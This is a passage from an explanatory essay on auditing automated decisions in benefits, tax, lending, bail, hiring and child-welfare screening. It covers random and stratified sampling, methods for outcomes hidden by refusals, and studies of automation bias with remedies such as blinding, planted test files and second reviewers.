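The Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), an anti-hunger group, overlooks this distinction when it treats the 43.81% as the share of people whom states wrongly turned away or cut off (FRAC, 2026). Its argument about incentives is stronger. Under a new law, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay for 5% to 15% of their residents' benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. FRAC objects that nothing comparable protects access to benefits. A state worried about overpaying can refuse doubtful claims, and any mistaken refusals will show up only in the sample of refusals, which doesn't affect how much the state owes.

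The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes a similar programme for unemployment insurance. Each week, every state draws random samples of payments and denials, and investigators reconstruct how the state handled each sampled claim. Over a year, a state samples 360 to 480 payments and 150 of each of three kinds of denial. *Monetary* denials go to people who earned too little to qualify, *separation* denials depend on how the person left the job, and *nonseparation* denials cover other reasons, such as not looking for work. A single sample of all denials might include very few of a rare kind.

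The payments need weights because the list has one entry for each weekly payment. Someone who has received benefits for 20 weeks appears on it 20 times, while someone who found work after a week appears once. An unweighted sample would make the typical claimant look long-term unemployed.

*Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a paper from the workers' rights organisation NELP, reports that in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, states improperly issued an average of 17.68% of monetary denials, 10.25% of separation denials and 13.11% of nonseparation denials. New Mexico's figure for monetary denials was 45.01%. An improper denial doesn't always mean that the state owed someone money. Investigators check only the reason the state gave, and the U.S. Department of Labor counts a denial as improper if that reason was wrong, even if the person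 was ineligible for another reason.

### Random tax audits

The IRS also audits some returns at random. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to study racial disparities. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used them in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* to study how errors on tax returns vary with income. The 2022 study weighted the random audits, which came from a stratified sample, and compared them with about 791,900 ordinary audits from 2014 alone, most of which the IRS had chosen because it suspected an error.

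Ordinary audits outnumber random audits eleven to one, but only the random audits, once weighted, can show how common errors are among all taxpayers. They show that the share of people who understated their tax by more than $200 rises roughly steadily with income, and that the average understatement is greatest in the top tenth. Yet in 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other income group except people with incomes of nearly $1 million. Anyone who looked only at where the IRS was finding errors could easily have thought that this pattern of audits made sense.

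Random selection doesn't help if auditors can't find the errors in a return. Black and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the random audits understate evasion by people with high incomes. The true gap in evasion between rich and poor is therefore probably wider than the audits suggest.

### Targeted review

A manager with ten reviewers may object that random sampling wastes their time, since 987 of the 1,000 unflagged files will be fine. If the aim is to find and correct mistakes, it makes more sense to start with the files most likely to contain them.

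Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested software that ranks applicants' files for human review. The software scores each applicant again as if they belonged to the advantaged group by sex, race and age, while leaving their qualifications unchanged. Reviewers start with the applicants whose scores change most. Barach counts a rejected applicant as harmed if the new score would have got them through.

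The test used American census records in place of job applications and counted an income above $50,000 as success. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% for a random 5%. Half of them were in the top 1%. The rest were much harder to find, and reviewers would have had to check 34% of all decisions to find 80% of the harmed applicants, and 54% to find 90%. These figures are hard to reconcile with Barach's description of the end of the queue as unaffected decisions that need no review.

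The test was also easy for the software, because the same calculation ranks the applicants and defines who was harmed. If an employer's system rejects people because of their postcode and nobody tells the software that postcode can reveal race, the software will neither rank those people highly nor count them as harmed. Barach acknowledges this, and also that the test used models trained for the study rather than a real employer's models.

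Even with a perfect ranking, the employer couldn't tell how common harm is. Of the 14,653 decisions in the test, about 132 (0.9%) harmed the applicant. The top 5% contained about 73 of these among 733 decisions, a rate of 10%. If the employer took that rate as typical, it would overstate the problem elevenfold. If it instead assumed that the remaining 95% of decisions were fine, it would estimate a rate of 0.5%, which is too low. The analysts in the benefits office made the same mistake, except that here reviewers selected the decisions.

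An office can get much of the benefit of targeting and still estimate the total number of errors if it samples likely errors at a higher rate and gives every other file some chance of selection. Suppose that 10,000 unflagged files scored just below the threshold and contain 600 wrongful claims, while the other 85,000 contain another 600. The office draws 500 files at random from each set. Reviewers can expect to find 30 wrongful claims in the first set and 3 or 4 in the second, compared with 13 in a simple random sample of 1,000 files. With weights of 20 for the first set and 170 for the second, the estimate still averages 1,200, and its margin is about ±660, the same as for the simple random sample.

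This works because the scores in the example are informative. If they weren't, the office would have opened too many files just below the threshold and the margin of error would be wider, but the estimate would still be right on average, which isn't guaranteed with a purely targeted review.

### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

The 987 people in the sample with rightful claims gave the office no reason to examine them. If reviewers contact them, they may have to find old payslips, or they may worry for weeks about losing their income. Black and colleagues point out that tax audits can be stressful and expensive, and people on low incomes may be waiting for a refund to pay the rent.

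Random review also does not pay for itself through the errors it finds. At the office's earlier figures, the 13 wrongful claims cost £900 each, or £11,700 in total. Examining 987 honest people at £100 each, including the cost of delay, would cost nearly £99,000. The reason to take the sample is to learn about the other 94,000 files, where missed cases cost the office more than £1 million.

The office can lighten the burden by reviewing claims after paying them, so that nobody waits for money, and by starting with documents it already holds. When investigators check payments in the unemployment programme, they interview only 0.67% of claimants in person, 33% by telephone and 47% by post or email. They do not interview the rest.

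Such reviews are limited because a file may not contain what reviewers need to know. Investigators checking denials don't interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the type of denial. A reviewer who never speaks to the claimant might repeat the original mistake, as happened when the South African bank checks counted a loan as income.

Oversampling makes the problem more awkward. To find out whether it treats group B fairly, the office opens one in 36 of the group's unflagged files in the stratified sample, compared with one in 154 of group A's. It therefore checks group B's unflagged files at more than four times the rate of group A's, in addition to the flags group B already receives. The office could spread the sample over several years or limit the extra checks to documents it already holds, but some people in group B may still reasonably resent them.

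Sampling also treats people unequally. If reviewers find that a SNAP household was overpaid, the state must recover the money, while a household with the same overpayment that wasn't sampled keeps it. If the law allowed it, an office that wanted only to measure errors could promise not to reclaim small overpayments found in the review. This would probably make people more willing to answer reviewers' questions honestly.

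Honest people would still be examined if the benefits office gave up random checks, though. The office already examines 4,200 of them because of wrong flags, which fall disproportionately on group B. Randomly checking unflagged cases would add fewer than a quarter as many examinations of honest people and spread them far more widely. It would also give the office its first evidence that group B makes wrongful claims no more often than group A, and so a reason to stop flagging group B's members nearly three times as often.

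## Estimating outcomes that a refusal prevents

Reviewers at a benefits office can reopen a refused claim and find out whether the person was entitled to the money. But when a bank refuses a loan, a judge detains a defendant or an employer rejects a candidate, the refusal prevents the outcome that would show whether the decision was right. Reviewers could check whether the bank used the right income figure, but even a random sample of refused applications wouldn't show whether the applicants would have repaid.

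To estimate what would have happened if a refused person had been approved, an analyst has to use another source, such as the outcomes of similar people whom a more lenient official approved. Every source requires assumptions, and sometimes those assumptions support only a range of estimates.

### Comparing a model with a lenient official

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which starts with the official who approves the most cases. Suppose a bank assigns loan applications to its officers at random, and a developer offers the bank a model that ranks applicants by risk.

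1. The most lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 applications, and 90 of those borrowers default.
2. The analyst uses the model to rank the 900 borrowers and removes the riskiest 100. The bank's records show that 40 of those 100 defaulted.
3. This leaves 800 approvals and 50 defaults, which the analyst compares with the results of a strict officer who also approved 800 of 1,000 applications.

| Per 1,000 applications | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
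|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Lenient officer, then model | 800 | 50 | 750 |
| Strict officer | 800 | 70 | 730 |

At the same approval rate, the model results in 20 fewer defaults than the strict officer. The analyst doesn't have to guess whether any refused applicant would have defaulted, because the model only turns approvals into refusals, and the bank knows how every approved loan turned out.

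The comparison is fair only if the officers received similar applicants. If the bank had sent its safest applicants to the lenient officer, the low number of defaults might have little to do with the model. The difference of 20 could also be due to chance, since its margin of error is about ±21 with 1,000 applications per officer. The bank would need more cases to be confident. Contraction also can't test a model that approves more than 900 applications, because no officer approved more than that.

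Another limitation is that contraction tests the model only as a second filter, after the lenient officer. On its own, the model would choose 800 people from all 1,000 applicants, perhaps including 30 whom the lenient officer refused. If 46 of the other 770 defaulted, the model's total could be anything from 46 to 76, because nobody knows how many of the 30 would have defaulted. The strict officer's total of 70 is within that range, so the model could do better or worse than the strict officer.

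Results from several officers can narrow the range, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose another officer, with a different random 1,000 applications, approved 760 people whom the model would also approve, and 740 of them repaid. Ignoring chance differences between the samples, at least 740 of the model's 800 borrowers would repay, and the lenient officer's results show that at least 46 would default. Total defaults would therefore be between 46 and 60, fewer than the strict officer's 70 whatever the missing outcomes are.

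If people make all the final decisions, a randomised comparison can give an exact difference instead of a range. D'Amour discusses trials in which some officials see a model's advice and others don't, and the same reasoning applies to the lenient and strict officers. The lenient officer approved 810 people who repaid, and the strict officer approved 730. Since their applicants were alike, the strict officer must have refused about 80 more people who would have repaid, although nobody can say which ones. Being strict also avoided 20 defaults, so it is worthwhile only if a default costs the bank more than four times as much as a wrong refusal.

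The bank can see the defaults and loses money on them. A wrong refusal harms the applicant, and nobody sees the mistake. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to prefer the strict officer.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Economists have used differences in leniency between officials to estimate how risky a whole population is, including the people those officials refused. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) covers 595,186 cases before 268 New York City judges from 2008 to 2013. Courts there rotate judges through shifts, so which judge a defendant faces is close to random within a given courtroom and period. The outcome was pretrial misconduct, meaning a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again.

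If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the true average risk. No judge released everyone, but some came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They did this separately by race and estimated an average risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

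With these averages, an analyst can compare how judges treat people who would behave in the same way. Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 white defendants, and 20 of the 75 commit misconduct. If the average risk among white defendants is 35%, then 35 of the 100 would commit misconduct if all were released, and 65 would not. The judge therefore released 20 of the 35 (57%) and 55 of the 65 (85%). The analyst repeats the calculation for Black defendants and compares the percentages.

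Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 points of this gap to judges releasing white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the rest to the difference in average risk between the two groups.

The split depends on how the researchers extend the trend. Their main estimate uses a flexible curve. Using a straight line instead lowers Black defendants' estimated risk to 40.0% and raises the gap between people with the same potential for misconduct to 5.4 points. As a check, the researchers extrapolated the misconduct rate predicted from defendants' records, which they already knew for everyone, and came close to the true averages. They couldn't test their assumption that bail judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release.

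The outcome measure is also questionable, because an arrest is partly a police decision. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the study overstates those defendants' risk and probably understates how differently judges treat them.

The same economists applied the method to a risk model in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020). The model didn't use race, but it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. When the researchers measured the gap only among released defendants, it was 1.2 points smaller. Selective labels therefore distorted this fairness measure only slightly in New York, but the researchers needed the correction to establish that.

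Correcting the model itself made more difference. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) estimates how much each input, such as past convictions, differs between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and subtracts that difference before training the model. A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential. The corrected model removed the gap and cut the mean squared error by 12.1%. However, it may face legal challenges in the United States because the adjustment explicitly uses race.

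These studies impose no new burden on defendants, since they analyse decisions that judges have already made. But they work only because equally risky defendants were released or jailed depending on which judge was on duty.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes general conditions for estimating these outcomes. It treats the assignment of officials as an *instrumental variable*, which affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Officials must make different decisions about people with the same records, and their assignment must be unrelated to anything the records leave out. An automated system that applies one threshold to everybody does not meet these conditions or the requirements of contraction. A bank that replaces all its officers with such a system treats applicants more consistently but loses the variation in decisions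 that it could have used to check the system.

### Approving some people the system would refuse

A bank can create new variation by approving a few applicants whom its system would refuse. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose two limits on these exceptions. The bank approves no one below a set floor, and it approves only some of the applicants between that floor and the normal threshold. It can adjust both limits as it learns.

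Suppose the bank normally requires a credit score of 600 and sets the floor at 560. Of 2,000 applicants who score between 560 and 599, it approves 100 at random, and 15 of them default. The estimated default rate for the whole band is 15%, give or take 7 percentage points. If a default costs the bank £2,000 and a repaid loan earns it £200, it breaks even at a default rate of 9.1%. The bank was probably right to refuse these applicants, although the break-even rate is within the margin of error. The experiment cost it £13,000, which is £30,000 in defaults minus £17,000 earned on the other loans.

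The floor keeps the bank from making its riskiest loans, but the bank also learns nothing directly about people who score below 560. Yang and colleagues prove that their method can still correct biased estimates of how scores are distributed among good and bad borrowers if each distribution has a single peak. If the people below the floor don't fit the assumed pattern, the bank has no data that would reveal the mistake.

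The bank could make the experiment cheaper by offering small loans, and an employer could offer internships instead of permanent jobs. The results would be less informative, because someone who repays £200 may still default on £5,000. In Yang and colleagues' model, offering everyone in the experiment the full loan corrects the data faster but can cost more. Their evidence comes from proofs and from experiments on existing data, including credit scores, so it doesn't show how real applicants would respond.

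Exploration can decrease over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies a simplified case in which the decider ignores differences between individuals. The best policy in that case is to accept people readily at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate, because each new outcome adds less to what the decider knows.

The £13,000 leaves out the effect on borrowers. The 85 who repay get loans they would otherwise have been refused, but the 15 who default may be left with debts and a worse credit record. Exploration is much harder to defend in bail decisions, where releasing people at random despite a judge's concerns could endanger victims, who would get nothing in return.

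### Working out which answers are possible

An institution that can't experiment and has no lenient official can still calculate the lowest and highest possible default rates. The strict officer approved 800 applicants, of whom 70 defaulted, and refused 200. If none of the 200 would have defaulted, the default rate for all 1,000 applicants is 7%. If all 200 would have defaulted, it is 27%. This range requires no assumptions about the refused applicants, but it may be too wide to be useful.

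Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by limiting how much refused applicants are assumed to differ from approved ones. The default rate among approved applicants was 8.75%. If the bank assumes that refused applicants would default between one and three times as often, the rate for all applicants is between 8.8% and 12.3%. The multiple should have some basis in data. In the earlier example, the lenient officer made 100 more loans than the strict one and had 20 more defaults. The default rate on the extra loans was therefore 20%, or 2.3 times the strict officer's rate.

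The bank can also calculate what multiple would change its decision. With a break-even rate of 9.1%, lending to the refused applicants would be profitable only if they defaulted at most 1.04 times as often as approved ones. That seems unlikely if the officer had any skill, so the bank can keep refusing them without knowing their exact default rate.

Sometimes a bank can choose between two models without narrowing the range. Suppose its current model approves 100 salaried applicants and refuses 100 self-employed ones. In the past, officers approved 80 out of every 100 applicants of each kind, and 45 of the 80 salaried borrowers and 70 of the 80 self-employed ones repaid. Because 20 outcomes in each hundred are unknown, between 45 and 65 of the salaried applicants would repay, and between 70 and 90 of the self-employed ones. Approving the self-employed applicants instead would therefore be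 more accurate whatever the unknown outcomes are. If both kinds of applicant belong to the same racial group, the swap also leaves that group's approval rate unchanged.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* develops a general test for improvements of this kind. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if making it fairer, or more accurate for either of two groups, would make it worse on another of these measures. In the main case, accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by the gap between the groups' approval rates. The test checks whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, the paper constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

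This could matter in American employment law, which may require an employer to replace a hiring procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve its legitimate interests. The paper is theoretical, though, and in October 2026 the researchers were still developing the software and applying the method to real data.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Contraction relies on disagreement between officials, but in some cases they hardly ever disagree. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants charged with murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no lenient judge whose decisions can be used. Weighting can't solve this problem either, since a case with no chance of release would need an infinite weight.

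De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest treating near-unanimous refusals as if their outcomes were known. They train a model to predict officials' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, they record the outcome the officials expected.

The researchers tested this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Hotline staff choose which calls to investigate, and the researchers knew only for investigated calls whether the child was later placed outside the home. Adding the staff's expected outcomes made little difference, because staff were rarely that consistent in dismissing calls. The researchers then altered the data so that confident dismissals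 were common and always correct. With this data, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, but testing it on investigated calls didn't reveal this.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. If every loan officer had refused applicants from one neighbourhood out of prejudice, the method would record all of those applicants as defaulters. A model that learned the prejudice would then appear accurate. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge the problem of shared bias but leave it to future work.

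Another option is to ask several experts to estimate each missing outcome, which at least shows when they disagree. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew life support or another fatal condition intervened, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered if treatment had continued. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery.

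The researchers compared models with different weights on the experts' estimates. They also gave more weight to known poor outcomes in the models that used these estimates.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores experts | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Follows experts moderately | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
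| Follows experts closely | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The three models have almost identical AUROCs, but AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. A model that gave every patient a 50% chance would score 0.25, and the model closest to the experts scored worse than that on patients whose outcomes were known. However, the model that did not use the experts' judgments gave patients whose outcomes were unknown far better chances than the experts did.

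Nobody can tell which model is right about the 1,429 patients. The experts may be too pessimistic, partly because doctors have seldom seen what happens when treatment continues in such cases. But the usual shortcut of recording these deaths as failures to recover is worse, because a model trained that way mostly learns when doctors withdraw treatment. Reviewing old cases doesn't harm those patients, but a hospital that treated the estimates as facts could end treatment too early for other patients.

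### Choosing a method

Leniency designs suit courts that already rotate their judges, and they could suit benefits offices or hospitals that assign cases similarly. An automated lender with a single threshold has more to gain from exploration, because it can keep the loans small and spread the losses over many customers.

These outcomes are harder to estimate in hiring, because an employer may fill only a few similar jobs a year and each new employee costs far more than a small loan. The employer could offer short paid trials to candidates who narrowly missed the cut, but some would have to give up other work to take part, and a few results would give only a rough estimate. Where experimenting would be dangerous, as with life support, expert judgement may be the only source of information about individual cases.

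Whatever the method, an institution should report a range when its answer depends on an assumption it can't check. In New York, the estimated racial gap in release rates, at equal potential for misconduct, was 4.2 percentage points using the curve and 5.4 using the straight line. A court administrator would have reason to act on either figure. But the bank that found a default rate between 8% and 22% can't tell whether such loans would make money, because its break-even rate of 9.1% lies inside the range. It could make another 300 exploratory loans, which would roughly halve the margin of error, or decide that the answer isn't worth the extra defaults.

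## Getting independent judgements from reviewers

The benefits office's estimates so far assume that reviewers judge every file correctly. But reviewers who can see the system's decision may repeat its mistakes, and the office would then count those mistakes as correct decisions.

### The case against human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments depend on human reviewers without evidence that people can do what the policies require. Green surveyed 41 documents, mostly laws and bills. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some let officials override the machine, and some call for "meaningful" human review without defining it.

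Most of the research Green cites is discouraging. When police in London tried out live facial recognition, they judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool would release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies don't help much. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

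Green's second argument is that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the software were more responsible than the officers who used it. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

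Green writes about people who judge each prediction as the system makes it, rather than people who re-examine a sample of finished decisions. But a reviewer who sees a high score on the first page of an old file could be influenced in much the same way.

### Experiments on hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first asked members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers then trained systems to predict how well each person would do. One kind of system used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the other kind used neither.

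Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire for the sums or whom to lend to. About a third had no advice, a third had advice from a discriminatory system and a third from a fair one. The researchers told them which kind they had, and paid them according to how well the applicants they chose performed.

The advice had only a weak effect. Participants followed even the strongest recommendations 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But they were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and they rated the two as equally fair.

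The effects on discrimination were mixed. Without advice, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The discriminatory system made them less likely to choose Italians, and it turned male participants' preference for women into a preference for men. The executive summary describes this as a bias against women in general, but the detailed results show that, across all participants, both kinds of system reduced an existing bias against men. The fair system did not change German participants' bias against Italians.

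Participants didn't choose well, either. Bankers without advice got back an average of 109 points on a loan of 100, about what they would have got by choosing at random, and advice made no real difference. If participants had followed every recommendation, they would have got back 115 points with the fair system and 120 with the discriminatory one. Those two figures are probably too high, because the researchers had trained the systems on the same applicants.

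These results support Green, because professionals who knew that a system discriminated did not discount its advice. But the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant and had no documents to check. An official with a claimant's payslips has a much better chance of noticing that a flag is wrong.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that advice could have a much stronger influence. They asked 528 people to screen résumés with the help of simulated AI models. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants saw a job description and five candidates: two white men; two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic; and one unqualified candidate, included to disguise the study's purpose.

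*BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports that people in one experiment chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates when working without AI. With a racially biased AI, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Kyra Wilson, the experiment's lead author, said that people accepted the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious. But Wilson and colleagues also report that biased advice could sway people who thought it was poor or unimportant.

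The 90% and the 55% measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. The effect may be stronger because participants choosing among several qualified candidates lose nothing by accepting a suggestion. Reviewers may be in a similar position with borderline files, where either answer is easy to defend. The screening was only an exercise, and people might take more care when someone's job depends on it.

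### Evidence from real decisions

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on real applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application alongside a score from 1 to 10 based on the university's past admissions. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of applicants and the other on two years. For each application, they chose at random which model's score to show.

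The models disagreed about 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. If the officers were following the scores, they should have admitted these applicants more often when shown the higher of the two scores. The university admitted 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference, 0.42 percentage points before rounding, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

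The experiment rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But with so few places available, a one-point rise would improve a typical applicant's chances by about a quarter, so an effect that matters to applicants is still possible. The models also differed mostly on applicants with middling scores, few of whom get in, although the researchers found no consistent effect among high scorers either.

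Lee and colleagues say their result doesn't show that oversight was effective. The officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but discounted small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. Officers might rely more on a score that came with a recommendation. There is also no correct list of admissions to compare their decisions with.

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, an AI system recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can look through the list before searching for more candidates, or skip it and only do their own search. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and compared the rates at which recruiters contacted women and men in the database, using a ratio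 where 1 means equal rates.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The system's top recommendations, if contacted automatically | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| – found in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters corrected part of the system's imbalance. But the candidates they chose from the list were still less balanced than those found by recruiters who skipped it, so the better overall result came from the searches that recruiters did after using the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list improved those searches. That may be right, but recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so they may have used it more for jobs where a balanced selection was easier.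 The ratio also doesn't measure whether recruiters contacted the right people, and Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs.

The best counter-evidence to Green is an older paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which used further records from the Allegheny County child-maltreatment hotline. In 2016, the county began to show hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. A technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers could later work out what the score should have been.

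They looked for two kinds of automation bias. In an *error of omission*, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a mistaken flag despite evidence against it. At the benefits office, passing a wrongful claim because it has a low score would be an error of omission, and refusing a rightful one because it has a high score would be an error of commission.

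The county's system labelled the highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. Staff investigated 66% of the labelled calls, but only 57% of those labelled because of the fault. Among calls with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high than too low, except in the highest band.

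De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did so well. They could still consult the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also didn't explain its scores, and an explanation might have discouraged them from checking the records. The researchers couldn't test these reasons separately. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a "right" score was only the model's estimate. What the caller said may still have justified an investigation that the corrected score wouldn't have required.

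Green's first argument therefore seems too sweeping. Experienced staff with access to the original evidence can sometimes notice when a score is wrong. But the results vary so much between workplaces that the benefits office can't assume its own reviewers will do the same. It can't find out by asking them either, because in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, how much participants said they relied on the system was unrelated to how often they followed it.

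### What reviewers should see

Suppose the office's reviewers can see which files the system flagged. They are suspicious of flagged files, so they catch 95% of the wrongful claims among them but also misjudge 10% of the rightful ones as wrongful. They are less careful with unflagged files, where they catch only 40% of the wrongful claims and misjudge 0.5% of the rightful ones. If they reviewed all 100,000 applications, they would report 1,180 claims as wrongful among the flagged files and 949 among the rest. Because the reviewers defer to the system, it would seem to flag 55% of all wrongful claims, when it really flags 40%.

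The simplest remedy is *blinding*, which means hiding the score and the flag from reviewers. Experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues support this. They compared people who had advice with people who had none, and found that biased advice could change people's choices. But neither group tested blinding in a review of finished decisions, where reviewers have more time and a fuller file.

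Hiding the score achieves little if the reviewer knows why the file is there. A reviewer who receives only flagged files, or who works in a unit called "suspected fraud", already knows what the system decided. The office can mix flagged files with randomly chosen unflagged ones and give them all the same cover sheet. This random control sample lets the office measure missed cases and also stops reviewers from assuming that every file is suspicious.

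The office also has to remove other clues that the system flagged a file, such as a letter asking the claimant for more documents or a note that the payment was delayed. Reviewers need any documents the claimant sent in reply, but not the letter itself. If the office can't separate the two, it could test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess which files the system had flagged. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

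Blinding has a cost, because the system may have noticed something that a reviewer would miss. The office can avoid most of this cost by asking reviewers to judge first and see the output afterwards:

1. The reviewer reads the file and records a verdict, the reasons for it and how certain it is.
2. The office's software locks that verdict and reveals the score and the flag.
3. The reviewer can then give a second verdict, with a reason for any change.

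The office uses the first verdict to measure the system and the second to decide whether to reopen the claim. From the record, it can also see how often reviewers change their minds to agree with the system. The studies above support the first step, but they don't show whether revealing the output later leads to better final decisions. Recruiters at Jobindex, by contrast, looked at the recommendations before searching for themselves, and their searches became more balanced. Seeing the output first may sometimes help people decide, but it is a poor way to measure the system independently.

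### Planted errors and second readers

The fault at the Allegheny hotline accidentally tested the staff. An office can run such a test deliberately by planting files whose right answer it already knows. Some should be wrongful claims, to see how many the reviewers catch, and some should be rightful ones, to see how many they wrongly flag. To measure automation bias, the office can give the same planted file to two reviewers, showing one a low score and the other a high score, and repeat this with enough files to see whether the score changes their verdicts.

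De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a randomised trial with false scores on real reports of child abuse would be unethical. A benefits office can avoid that problem by planting copies of closed files, since nobody's money depends on the verdict. The office should still tell reviewers that some files are tests, without saying which. The ICO recommends similar "mystery shopping" exercises but doesn't cite a trial of their effects. Planted files would also give the office some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

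A second reviewer can reveal mistakes in ordinary files, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Suppose two reviewers separately judge 1,000 files, of which 20 are wrongful claims. Each catches 80% of the wrongful claims and wrongly flags 2% of the rightful ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they both flag about 13 files, both pass about 942 and disagree on about 45.

They agree on 95.5% of the files, which sounds excellent. But most claims are obviously fine, so even reviewers who condemned files at random would agree most of the time. A common measure called *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

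kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Each reviewer condemns 3.56% of the files, so chance alone would produce agreement on 93.1% of them (0.0356² + 0.9644²). Kappa is then (0.955 − 0.931)/(1 − 0.931), or about 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An office that published only the 95.5% agreement rate would be hiding a serious problem, because when one of these reviewers condemns a file, the other agrees only 37% of the time.

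The disagreements also help correct mistakes. One reviewer alone would make about 24 mistakes in the 1,000 files. If a senior panel correctly settled the 45 disputed files, only about one mistake would remain, because the two reviewers would rarely make the same one. This estimate is calculated rather than measured in a trial, and it assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both learned the rules from the same outdated manual, they would agree on the wrong answer and the panel would never see the file. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's verdict, and ideally should come from another team.

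### Time, authority and independence

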